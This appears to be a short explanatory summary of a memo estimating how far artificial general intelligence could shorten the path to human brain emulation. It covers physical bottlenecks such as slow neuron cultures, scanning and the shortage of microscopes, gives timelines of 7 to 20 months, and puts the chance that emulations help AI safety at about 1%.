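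Advanced AI could shorten the wait for emulation, but probably not to nothing. The memo's author supposes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most mental work as well as people, arrives tomorrow and takes over the tracing, programming and design of experiments. The remaining steps are physical, and most have to happen in order:

1. Measuring the learning rules would take 3 to 12 months, because cultured neurons mature slowly.
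2. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing it with living mice would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

This adds up to between 7 and 20 months. The author thinks it could take about six months if simulations replace most of the experiments, everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment, but thinks more than a year is more likely.

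Even a year looks optimistic, because a three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist, and the world now makes a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The schedule also leaves little time to test whether the emulation learns properly. At five times human speed, checking a year of learning would take more than ten weeks, and if the test failed, the builders would have to correct the learning rule and start again. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work as much as people expect, because the process has dozens of steps that depend on one another and on living tissue.

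The memo's author estimates that all the emulation work done before artificial general intelligence arrives would shorten the later work by only half a month to three months, because the AI would redo most of it better. By the time an emulation was ready, other machines could already do the same work for far less money, unless governments had halted the development of other AI. The author sees about a 1% chance both that emulations would be useful for safety and that countries would agree on such a halt.
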